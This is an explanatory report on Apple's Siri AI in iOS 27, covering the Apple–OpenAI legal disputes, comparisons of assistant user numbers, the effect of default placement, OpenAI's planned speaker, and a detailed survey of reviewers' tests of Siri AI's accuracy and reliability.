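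In October OpenAI responded with a similar accusation. It told the judge that a former OpenAI employee had taken files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Neither side has proved its allegations.

In an older case, xAI and Musk's social network X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, alleging that the two companies had conspired to monopolize the markets for smartphones and chatbots. They also said that Apple ranked rival chatbots unfairly in the App Store, and that Grok was losing out on data from billions of iPhone users. Apple and OpenAI replied that their deal wasn't exclusive, but the judge let the case go ahead (MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025)).

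On September 14, 2026, the day Apple released iOS 27, Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple but not those against OpenAI. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) found no public terms. The court refused OpenAI's request to see the settlement, ruling the settlement irrelevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Apple promised Musk's companies anything, such as a place for Grok in the Siri menu. OpenAI has asked the judge to decide the rest of the case before trial, and no ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

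The lawsuits have not yet ended the partnership. In *Apple vs OpenAI lawsuit*, Ulanoff (2026) wrote in July that Apple's accusations could end it, but neither company seems to have announced a date for removing ChatGPT from Siri. Apple loses little by keeping ChatGPT, and removing it would give OpenAI a new complaint to raise in court. The partnership looks vulnerable in the long run, because Apple no longer needs ChatGPT in Siri and OpenAI says it gained almost nothing from the arrangement.

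### How many people use the rivals

OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. No other company reports its assistant's reach in exactly the same way.

| Assistant | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | December 2026 |
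| Gemini | 750 million | Monthly users of the Gemini app | February 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly users across Meta's apps | May 2025 |
| Alexa+ | 600 million | Alexa devices sold, nearly all of them able to run Alexa+ | January 2026 |
| Siri AI | 2.5 billion | Active Apple devices of every kind | January 2026 |

The figures for Gemini, from Google's parent company Alphabet, and for Meta AI, from Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, are older than ChatGPT's, and the current numbers are probably higher.

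A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, because someone who asks an assistant one question every four weeks appears in every monthly count but only one weekly count in four. The last two rows count devices rather than users. Amazon's figure covers devices sold, including Echo speakers that nobody uses, and Apple's covers active devices, including iPhones whose owners have never spoken to Siri. OpenAI's 1.2 billion counts people who chose to open a particular product that week.

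Comparing requests would be fairer, but the available numbers are from different years. Siri received more than 2.5 billion requests a day in November 2026. OpenAI gave the same figure for ChatGPT in July 2025, when ChatGPT had far fewer users than it does now. The requests also tend to differ, since people are more likely to ask ChatGPT to rewrite a page of text and Siri to set an alarm.

ChatGPT's growth slowed in early 2026 and then picked up. It had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February, and it reached a billion on July 31, later than OpenAI had planned. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) attributes the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic. By September 29, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (ПРАЙМ, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026).

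### Why Siri AI could take ChatGPT's casual users

Federico Viticci of MacStories predicted in July that Siri's new chatbot abilities would "pose a serious threat to OpenAI" and to its hold on people who use ChatGPT for free. Free users make up about 92% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Many of them presumably want a recipe, a quick fact or a politer email, and they have no subscription to cancel if they switch. If Siri AI handles these tasks well enough, they won't need to open another app.

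Apple has competed with smaller companies before by offering free alternatives to their products. IDC calls Apple's free writing and dictation features a "familiar trick" and points to startups such as WisprFlow, which sells iPhone software that turns dictation into clean text. Losing free users would hurt OpenAI because some of them would have become subscribers.

The best evidence for the power of defaults comes from web search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, largely by paying to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. These contracts covered about half of all US searches. Google spent more than $26 billion on them in 2021, which it would probably not have done if people readily changed their settings. In 2020 it estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its iPhone searches if Apple replaced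 it as the default.

Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only around 6% of all US searches. People who dislike Microsoft's products tend to avoid both Edge and Bing, which explains some of the difference, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

Mehta evidently thought defaults could also matter for AI. When he ordered remedies in September 2025, he barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as for search.

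Search is an imperfect comparison, however, because people who type a query into the browser's address bar use the default engine without ever choosing it. ChatGPT's users have already chosen it by installing the app or visiting the site, and many have a history there. They are used to ChatGPT and would have to try something new to use Siri AI. Being the default should help Siri AI most with iPhone owners who don't yet use a chatbot, and with short questions that people ask while doing something else.

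### Assistants that came with the device and were ignored

Samsung put its assistant, Bixby, on its main phones in 2017 and gave it its own button. Many owners wanted to use the button for something else, and Samsung eventually let them. In January 2025, Samsung chose Google's Gemini over Bixby as the assistant that opens when owners of its new flagship phone, the Galaxy S25, hold down the side button.

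Microsoft has twice built an assistant into Windows. It added Cortana to Windows 10 in 2015 and withdrew it in 2023. Its successor, Copilot, is in the Windows taskbar and has a key on many new keyboards. In October 2025 Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users across all its Copilots, including those that companies buy for programmers and office staff. Even this count equals less than 15% of the more than one billion computers that run Windows.

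Meta had more success in attracting users. It put Meta AI into the search boxes and chats of WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and had a billion monthly users by May 2025. This shows that prominent placement can get many people to try an assistant. But a monthly count doesn't measure how much they rely on it, because someone who tapped the icon once counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

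Bixby and Cortana were both poor at open questions, so their failures show only that people won't put up with a weak assistant just because it is built in, as the old Siri also showed. Copilot's record is more worrying for Apple, because Copilot used OpenAI's models for years and could answer much the same questions as ChatGPT. Many people went to ChatGPT anyway, including on computers where Copilot was one click away. Phones may be different, because people ask for help in the street or the car, where opening an app and typing takes more effort.

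### What has changed since September

OpenAI's announcements don't yet show any damage from Siri AI. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users two weeks after the release of iOS 27, about 200 million more than two months earlier. In early December it had "more than" 1.2 billion. This apparent slowdown isn't enough to conclude that Siri AI stopped ChatGPT's growth.

OpenAI's user figures are too coarse to show whether Siri AI has drawn people away from ChatGPT. OpenAI announces round figures, so the true total could have grown by tens of millions between announcements. Between 120 and 330 million iPhones probably have iOS 27 and the hardware for Siri AI. If every owner of these iPhones used ChatGPT in September and one in ten then stopped, ChatGPT would lose 12 to 33 million users, or 1% to 3% of its total. Ordinary growth elsewhere could easily hide that loss. Even if all of these owners left,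 ChatGPT would keep about three quarters of its weekly users.

A count of weekly users can also fail to show the kind of change Viticci expects. Someone who used to ask ChatGPT 20 questions a week and now asks Siri 15 of them still counts as a weekly ChatGPT user. The shift would show up in the number of prompts, or in the time people spend in ChatGPT's iPhone app. A good test would compare phones that have Siri AI with those that don't, such as the regular iPhone 15, before and after September 14. OpenAI's published totals combine all devices and countries, so they don't allow that comparison.

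### OpenAI builds its own device

OpenAI can't remove Apple's control over the iPhone, but it can try to sell people another device to talk to. In 2025 it agreed to buy io, a startup founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, for $6.5 billion. According to a Bloomberg report described in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026), the first product will be a smart speaker with a camera, a battery and no screen, and some of its parts will move on their own.

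Later reports described a doughnut-shaped speaker about the size of a puck that will cost more than $300 (TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026)) and may go on sale in 2027 (Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*). It is supposed to learn about its users and their surroundings. In February, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also working on a lamp and considering glasses.

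On its own speaker, OpenAI would decide which assistant answers, what that assistant may see and hear, and how many steps setup takes, none of which it could control inside Siri. The speaker also wouldn't need Apple's permission to listen in the background.

But a speaker that stays mostly at home doesn't replace a phone. It would have no more access to the owner's Messages history than the ChatGPT app does, and it would take years to reach many people. If OpenAI sold 10 million in the first year, a very good start for a new $300 device, that would still be less than one speaker for every 100 weekly ChatGPT users. Apple's lawsuit over the hardware team's work adds to the risk. For now, ChatGPT's future on phones depends much more on how well its app works than on the speaker.

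OpenAI is also moving toward work that Siri AI can't yet do. The press briefing where it gave its December user figures was about expanding its personal agents. If Siri AI takes over quick questions, an agent that spends an hour planning a trip or preparing a report gives people a reason to keep using ChatGPT, and perhaps to pay for it.

### Google does the same on Android

Google is in a better position than OpenAI to compete directly with Apple because it has its own operating system. In March 2025, it announced that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on Android phones, and it later extended the changeover into 2026. Like Siri AI, Gemini comes with the phone and has access that other assistants lack. Google reported more than three billion active Android devices in 2021, so its potential reach is larger than Apple's, although many of those devices are cheap or old.

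Google can pursue both strategies. Gemini is the default assistant on Android, and Apple pays Google for the technology behind Siri AI's models, so Google benefits if people mostly use whatever assistant comes with their phone. Google also offers Gemini as an iPhone app, so it can compete with ChatGPT for people who look for the strongest model.

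## How well Siri AI works in tests and reviews

Reviewers mostly agree that Siri AI is far better than the old Siri but weaker than the best chatbots on hard questions. They disagree about how reliably it finds things on the user's phone. Many of the reviews came out between June and August 2026, while Apple was still testing iOS 27, so they describe software that Apple kept changing until the September release. Reviewers rarely count successes and failures, so much of the evidence consists of impressions and single examples.

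The old Siri set a low standard. Daring Fireball's *Siri Is Super Dumb and Getting Dumber* (2025) reports that Paul Kafasis asked it who won each Super Bowl. Even with generous scoring, it named the right winner for only 20 of the 58 games played by then (34%).

Apple wanted the new Siri to be much better. *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes Mark Gurman's account of an internal meeting about the delay, where an Apple manager said the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Even at 80%, someone who makes five requests a day would get one failure a day on average.

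### Simple commands

Siri AI handles everyday phrasing much better than its predecessor. For Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, Nick Heer tried the first developer beta in June with requests from demonstrations of the original Siri. One was for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", a phrase the old Siri had always had trouble with and the new one handled "flawlessly". In a July test for Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better?*, Siri AI also handled follow-up requests about alarms correctly.

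Federico Viticci wrote in MacStories that month that he had more trouble using Siri AI with Apple's Reminders app. When it listed the tasks in two sections of a list, it added one from another section. It showed tasks due that day twice because he had linked Reminders to his calendar. When he asked for overdue tasks, it left some out, apologized when he complained, and then left them out again. Leaving out tasks is the worst of these mistakes because a user who trusts the list has no reason to look for missing ones.

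Siri AI also had trouble with questions about the phone itself in the beta. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, published in mid-July, reported that Siri AI gave up when asked about specific settings, without mentioning which menu to open. By August, Benjamin Mayo found that it could often give the steps for something it couldn't do itself. Apple may have improved this in the meantime, or the two testers may have asked about different things.

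### Finding things on the user's phone

In July, Viticci got poor results when he tested Siri AI with personal data. It found recent text messages reliably but struggled with older ones. He asked when the MacStories staff had taken time off the previous summer, knowing that an email in Apple's Mail app contained the answer. Siri AI found only a vague mention of a colleague resting after a break. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent, gave him the exact weeks within a minute.

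A rival did better than Siri AI at a task where Siri AI should have the advantage. Siri AI also returned an empty list when Viticci asked for the notes in a folder, and wrongly told him that a note contained no links. He wrote that he had not yet seen personal context improve a single answer.

Engadget's tester got better results that same month. Siri AI found passport photos and pictures of the tester's nieces. When the tester typed the name of an anime series, *Black Clover*, Siri AI brought up the episode they had last been watching in the Crunchyroll app. But it could find delivery updates only in Apple's Mail app, and the tester mainly used the Gmail app.

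*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) is the most detailed account of the released version. In it, Pogue published his requests from 24 hours of travel in late September. While packing, he asked through his watch when his flight left, and Siri AI told him. At the hotel desk, it gave him his loyalty number, so he didn't have to search his notes while other guests waited. It also found an email about his wife's conference ticket, and used his photos to name the barbecue restaurant they had visited on an earlier trip to Austin. He later found the relevant photo.

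Siri AI failed when he asked for the photo of himself with Tim Cook. He had never labelled Cook in his photo library, so it apparently had no name to search for. It immediately found photos of him at Apple Park, the company's headquarters, probably because the phone stores where it takes each picture.

Pogue's success doesn't necessarily mean that Apple had fixed the problems Viticci ran into. The email that answered Pogue's question about a man's former job at CNN was about two weeks old, while Viticci's missing email was about a year old. The restaurant and the loyalty number show that Siri AI can find some older material, but searching photos and notes is different from searching a large mail archive. Both accounts could be accurate if Siri AI is good with recent messages and unreliable with old ones. That would be a serious weakness, since people need the most help with things they have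 half forgotten.

### Questions about the world

Stuff's editor, Dan Grabham, compared Siri AI with ChatGPT in a July test, *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*, which prints both sets of answers in full. He found their accuracy similar and thought Siri's shorter answers suited a phone better. He had the same impression after an earlier comparison with Gemini.

| Question | Siri AI | ChatGPT |
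|---|---|---|
| Subway from Times Square to Coney Island | 60 to 70 minutes, $2.90 | 50 to 70 minutes, $2.90 |
| Sheep left when "all but 9" of 17 die | 9 | 9 |
| Price of a ball, in a well-known trick question | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Tomorrow's weather, flying from London to Sydney | Sydney: cloudy, possible drizzle, 15–19°C | London: about 30°C. Sydney: sunny, about 15°C |
| Winner of the 2034 World Cup | Not yet played | Not yet played |
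| Time for 100 machines to make 100 widgets | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| When two trains meet | 11:13:20 | 11:12, then corrected to 11:13:20 |

The other three questions asked for a view on lying, a short poem, and something the assistant didn't know. Grabham preferred ChatGPT's poem.

These questions were too easy to show a difference between the two assistants. The sheep, ball and widget puzzles are famous and probably appear many times in language models' training data. Both sets of answers repeat Grabham's labels, including "Hallucination check" for the World Cup question. If the prompt included these labels, it revealed that the World Cup question was a trap.

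Grabham also missed a mistake in his review. The New York subway fare had gone up to $3 in January 2026, so the price both assistants gave was out of date, but he counted their transport answers among the good ones. He didn't check which of the two Sydney forecasts was right either.

*Siri AI Beta* (2026), a collection of opinions on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes John Voorhees, who also found Siri's knowledge two to three weeks out of date in places. He still preferred it to an ad-filled web search for planning a day trip. He called its first suggestions for Chicago "middle-of-the-road", but said that follow-up questions improved them and that the answers linked to their sources. Dan Moren, quoted in the same post, found Siri AI impressive at times but said it misunderstood requests and made things up, as other chatbots do.

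Siri AI had some of its best results and some odd failures when identifying objects through the camera. Viticci photographed a sailing ship in Gaeta, Italy, and Siri AI correctly identified it as the *Palinuro*, an Italian navy training vessel. Engadget's tester found that it could identify a Muji pen down to the size of its nib, but not a Tiki cup from Ikea.

Siri AI also did well on a general-knowledge question in Pogue's September log. He couldn't remember which three old women of Greek mythology shared one eye, and guessed the Furies. Siri AI correctly identified them as the Graeae and gave each woman's name.

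Siri AI did less well when he asked for the nearest food. It sent him to a vending machine 450 feet away that was inside a locked federal building. The location was presumably correct, but Siri AI didn't account for the fact that he couldn't get in.

Several reviewers preferred Siri AI for quick questions because it was easier to reach, though they didn't claim it knew more. Mayo wrote in *The New Siri AI* that it was good enough for trivia and much more convenient than opening ChatGPT. These reviews support the part of Apple's plan that depends on Siri AI being built into the phone.

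### Tasks that involve several apps

Siri AI's results were weakest when one step depended on another. In July, Viticci asked it to run his latest screenshot through a shortcut (a small automated routine) that adds a picture of a phone around the image. It chose the wrong screenshot and then said it couldn't perform the two actions in sequence. When he asked it to copy the screenshot instead, it asked him to confirm before telling him it couldn't.

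He had more success when Siri AI could work within one app. While looking at a route in Apple Maps, he said in a mix of Italian and English that he wanted to avoid the mountain roads and use the motorway. Siri AI suggested driving a little farther south to another entrance and built a multi-stage route that he called perfect. It also created a note in Drafts, a third-party app whose developer had added support for Siri AI early.

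The beta's restrictions were less of a problem when Siri AI had to choose a messaging app. In *Siri AI Hands On*, it responded to a request for a text message by checking whether to use Apple's Messages or Meta's Messenger. But Mayo pointed out in August that it couldn't press on-screen buttons by itself, so it had to refuse any request outside its list of available actions. He noted that Claude and Codex will move the mouse on a Mac and keep working until they finish.

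Accounts of the released version are more positive, though they mostly describe simpler tasks. Pogue photographed a restaurant bill and had Siri AI divide it among his friends, and he sent his wife the photo he was looking at by saying "Send this to Nicki." None of the requests in his log needed a series of actions in different apps like the one the beta failed to complete. In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell thought the failures in Pogue's larger set of 125 requests showed that Apple should connect Siri AI to more apps, including its own Health app.

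### Long answers and research

Viticci found that Siri AI often failed with a general "something went wrong" message, and that this seemed to happen more when it took longer to process a request. He suspected that Apple's largest server model was the cause. ChatGPT and Gemini show when they are working through a harder problem, but Siri AI didn't, so he couldn't tell whether it was still working or had failed. Sometimes a question failed when he spoke it but worked when he typed it a few seconds later.

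In July, Viticci called Siri AI "a much better Siri" and said it would probably be a massive success, even though the leading companies' models were "in a completely different league". His view had changed little by September, when his review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, was published. He called the assistant "a breath of fresh air" but still found its models "subpar", and he couldn't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. The review appeared on release day, so it is based largely on the summer's test versions.

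MacSparky's *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri* (2026) reports that the technology journalist Joanna Stern found Siri AI very good after a week, and agrees with her. But the writer also uses Claude with a set of connected tools, and says this combination will "run circles around" Siri.

Ryan Christoffel's July review, *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, was much warmer. After more than a month with the beta, he wrote that the new Siri had met all three of his wishes: knowledge of the world, real conversations, and the same abilities on every Apple device. He calls himself a casual user who mostly uses AI in place of search, and suspects that the average iPhone owner is much the same.

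The two reviewers disagree less than their headlines suggest. None of Christoffel's three wishes requires finding a year-old email or finishing a long piece of research, so Siri AI could fulfill all three and still fail at most of what Viticci tried. Christoffel is probably right that his needs are more typical, but Viticci warns against assuming that ordinary people won't notice the difference. Many already use ChatGPT and can tell whether an assistant is useful.

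Tom's Guide and Engadget both gave Siri AI mixed reviews. In *I spent a week with Siri AI*, the Tom's Guide tester liked the June beta but thought it was far from polished enough for most people. Engadget called Siri AI "practical but plain" in its headline. Its reviewer wrote that it succeeded as an assistant for everyday phone tasks but had few remarkable features and still had a lot of catching up to do.

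### Speed and voice

Siri AI can save time even when it answers slowly. Viticci estimated that identifying the ship took five seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds to take a photo, open ChatGPT and upload the image. Most of the saving came from skipping those steps, because holding down the camera button opened Siri directly.

Siri AI saves little time on the simplest commands, which the old Siri already handled quickly. Techlicious' tester found the July beta slightly slower than the old Siri, though not enough to be annoying. The delay was still there at release. In late September, Heer (2026) wrote in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* that the software was really capable but took several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. A likely cause is that a language model now has to interpret every request, even one as short as "pause".

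Viticci and Engadget's tester both liked the new voices. Engadget's tester finds most assistants too chipper or too slow, and liked being able to adjust Siri's pace. In July, the adjustable voices were available only in American English, with one male and one female version.

Reviewers disagreed about dictation. Engadget's tester found it much more accurate, particularly with punctuation, while Mayo thought it still felt "a bit behind". They may have used different phones, since Apple's improved dictation needs a recent model with more memory. Mayo added that Siri AI could usually understand what he meant anyway. In September, Pogue corrected a dictation error by telling Siri AI to change "except" to "accept".

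Two TechRadar comparisons also favored Siri AI as a voice assistant. *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* gave it five jobs that the tester normally gave to ChatGPT's voice mode, and the tester hadn't expected it to be so good, according to the headline. *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* reported that talking to Gemini on a Pixel 10 Pro XL took extra setup, whereas every way of reaching Siri on an iPhone led to the same assistant. That advantage may already have shrunk, because while the tester was writing, Google emailed to say that Gemini had replaced its older assistant on all the tester's compatible devices.

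### How much the tests can prove

Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026) also praised Siri AI, calling the June beta a solid start. Because the publication focuses on Android, the praise for Siri AI is harder to dismiss as loyalty to Apple. The tests differ too much in length and method for an average of their verdicts to be meaningful.

| Tester | Software | Extent of the test | Compared with | Verdict |
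|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority | June beta | 48 hours | Gemini | Impressive but imperfect |
| Tom's Guide | June beta | One week | No formal comparison | Promising but unpolished |
| MacStories | June and July betas | One month | ChatGPT Work, on one email search | Much better Siri, but inconsistent |
| Engadget | July beta | Everyday use | No formal comparison | "Practical but plain" |
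| Stuff | July beta | 10 questions | ChatGPT | Similar accuracy, shorter answers |
| Six Colors, on Pogue's tests | September release | 125 requests | No formal comparison | "Quite good" |
| Pogue | September release | 14 requests in a day | No formal comparison | 12 worked |
| Heer | September release | Everyday use | Old Siri | Very capable, sometimes slow |

The score of 12 out of 14 (86%) comes from counting the requests in Pogue's log and treating the Tim Cook photo and the locked building as failures. With a sample this small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 96%, even if the requests were a random selection. That range includes the "two-thirds to 80%" that Apple considered too unreliable to release in 2025, so the log alone is not enough evidence that Siri AI has become more dependable than the version Apple held back.

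The selection wasn't random, either, since Pogue says he picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential. His 125 requests would give a much more precise estimate, to within about six percentage points if the success rate were similar, but that estimate would still apply only to one man's phone and the requests he thought of.

A reviewer's choice of apps and phone also affects the result. People who write for Apple-focused sites are likely to keep their mail, notes and tasks in Apple's apps, where Siri AI has the most access. Engadget's tester used Gmail and immediately found a gap in that access. *Siri AI Hands On* used an iPhone 16 Pro Max, which can't run Apple's strongest on-device model, while Tom's Guide used an iPhone 17 Pro, which can.

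Questions about private content are the hardest to score. Readers can check the date of a World Cup, but they can't look through Pogue's inbox to see whether Siri AI picked the right email. Reviewers also probably undercount the items Siri AI misses, since Viticci caught one only because he remembered the email.

Repeating a request can also change the outcome, so a single attempt may not show how reliably Siri AI handles it. When Viticci typed a request for the latest single by the singer Phoebe Bridgers, he got a two-year-old record, but he got the correct answer when he asked aloud.

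A fairer test would load the same invented emails, messages and photos onto several phones, let each assistant read them, and ask the same questions many times. The testers would know the right answers in advance and could publish all the test material. They could also include old mail and similar-looking bookings, which Siri AI seems most likely to get wrong.

### What Apple has fixed since the summer

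Memory is the clearest improvement since the October update. In July, Techlicious' tester had advised readers to keep their expectations of it low. Viticci's mix of Italian and English already worked in July, but Italian was not among the languages Apple officially added in October.

Snell's complaint about missing app connections still applies to most users, because the integrations Apple opened up in November won't reach them until spring.

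It is harder to tell whether Siri AI has become more reliable. The September reviewers complain much less about error messages than Viticci did in July, which suggests Apple fixed at least the worst of them. Their remaining complaints are about slow responses to simple commands, photos of people without labels, and weak models. The first two look like software problems that an update could fix. Better models will take longer and depend partly on Google.

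### Learning to use Siri again

Even reviewers who like the new Siri have to remind themselves to use it. Snell wrote that he had trained himself so thoroughly not to use Siri that he struggled to remember it outside of tests. Heer said much the same, and added that people would have to overcome 15 years of distrust. Christoffel had long used Siri only for a few jobs, such as reminders, timers and music, because he had learned from its failures not to try anything else.

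Pogue's experience shows that the habit can change. By late September he had largely stopped opening apps to look things up and asked Siri AI instead. But he had been using the beta all summer, and writing about technology gave him a reason to persist. iPhone owners who gave up on Siri years ago may never discover that it has improved, and those who try it again may be less forgiving than Pogue if the first answer is wrong.
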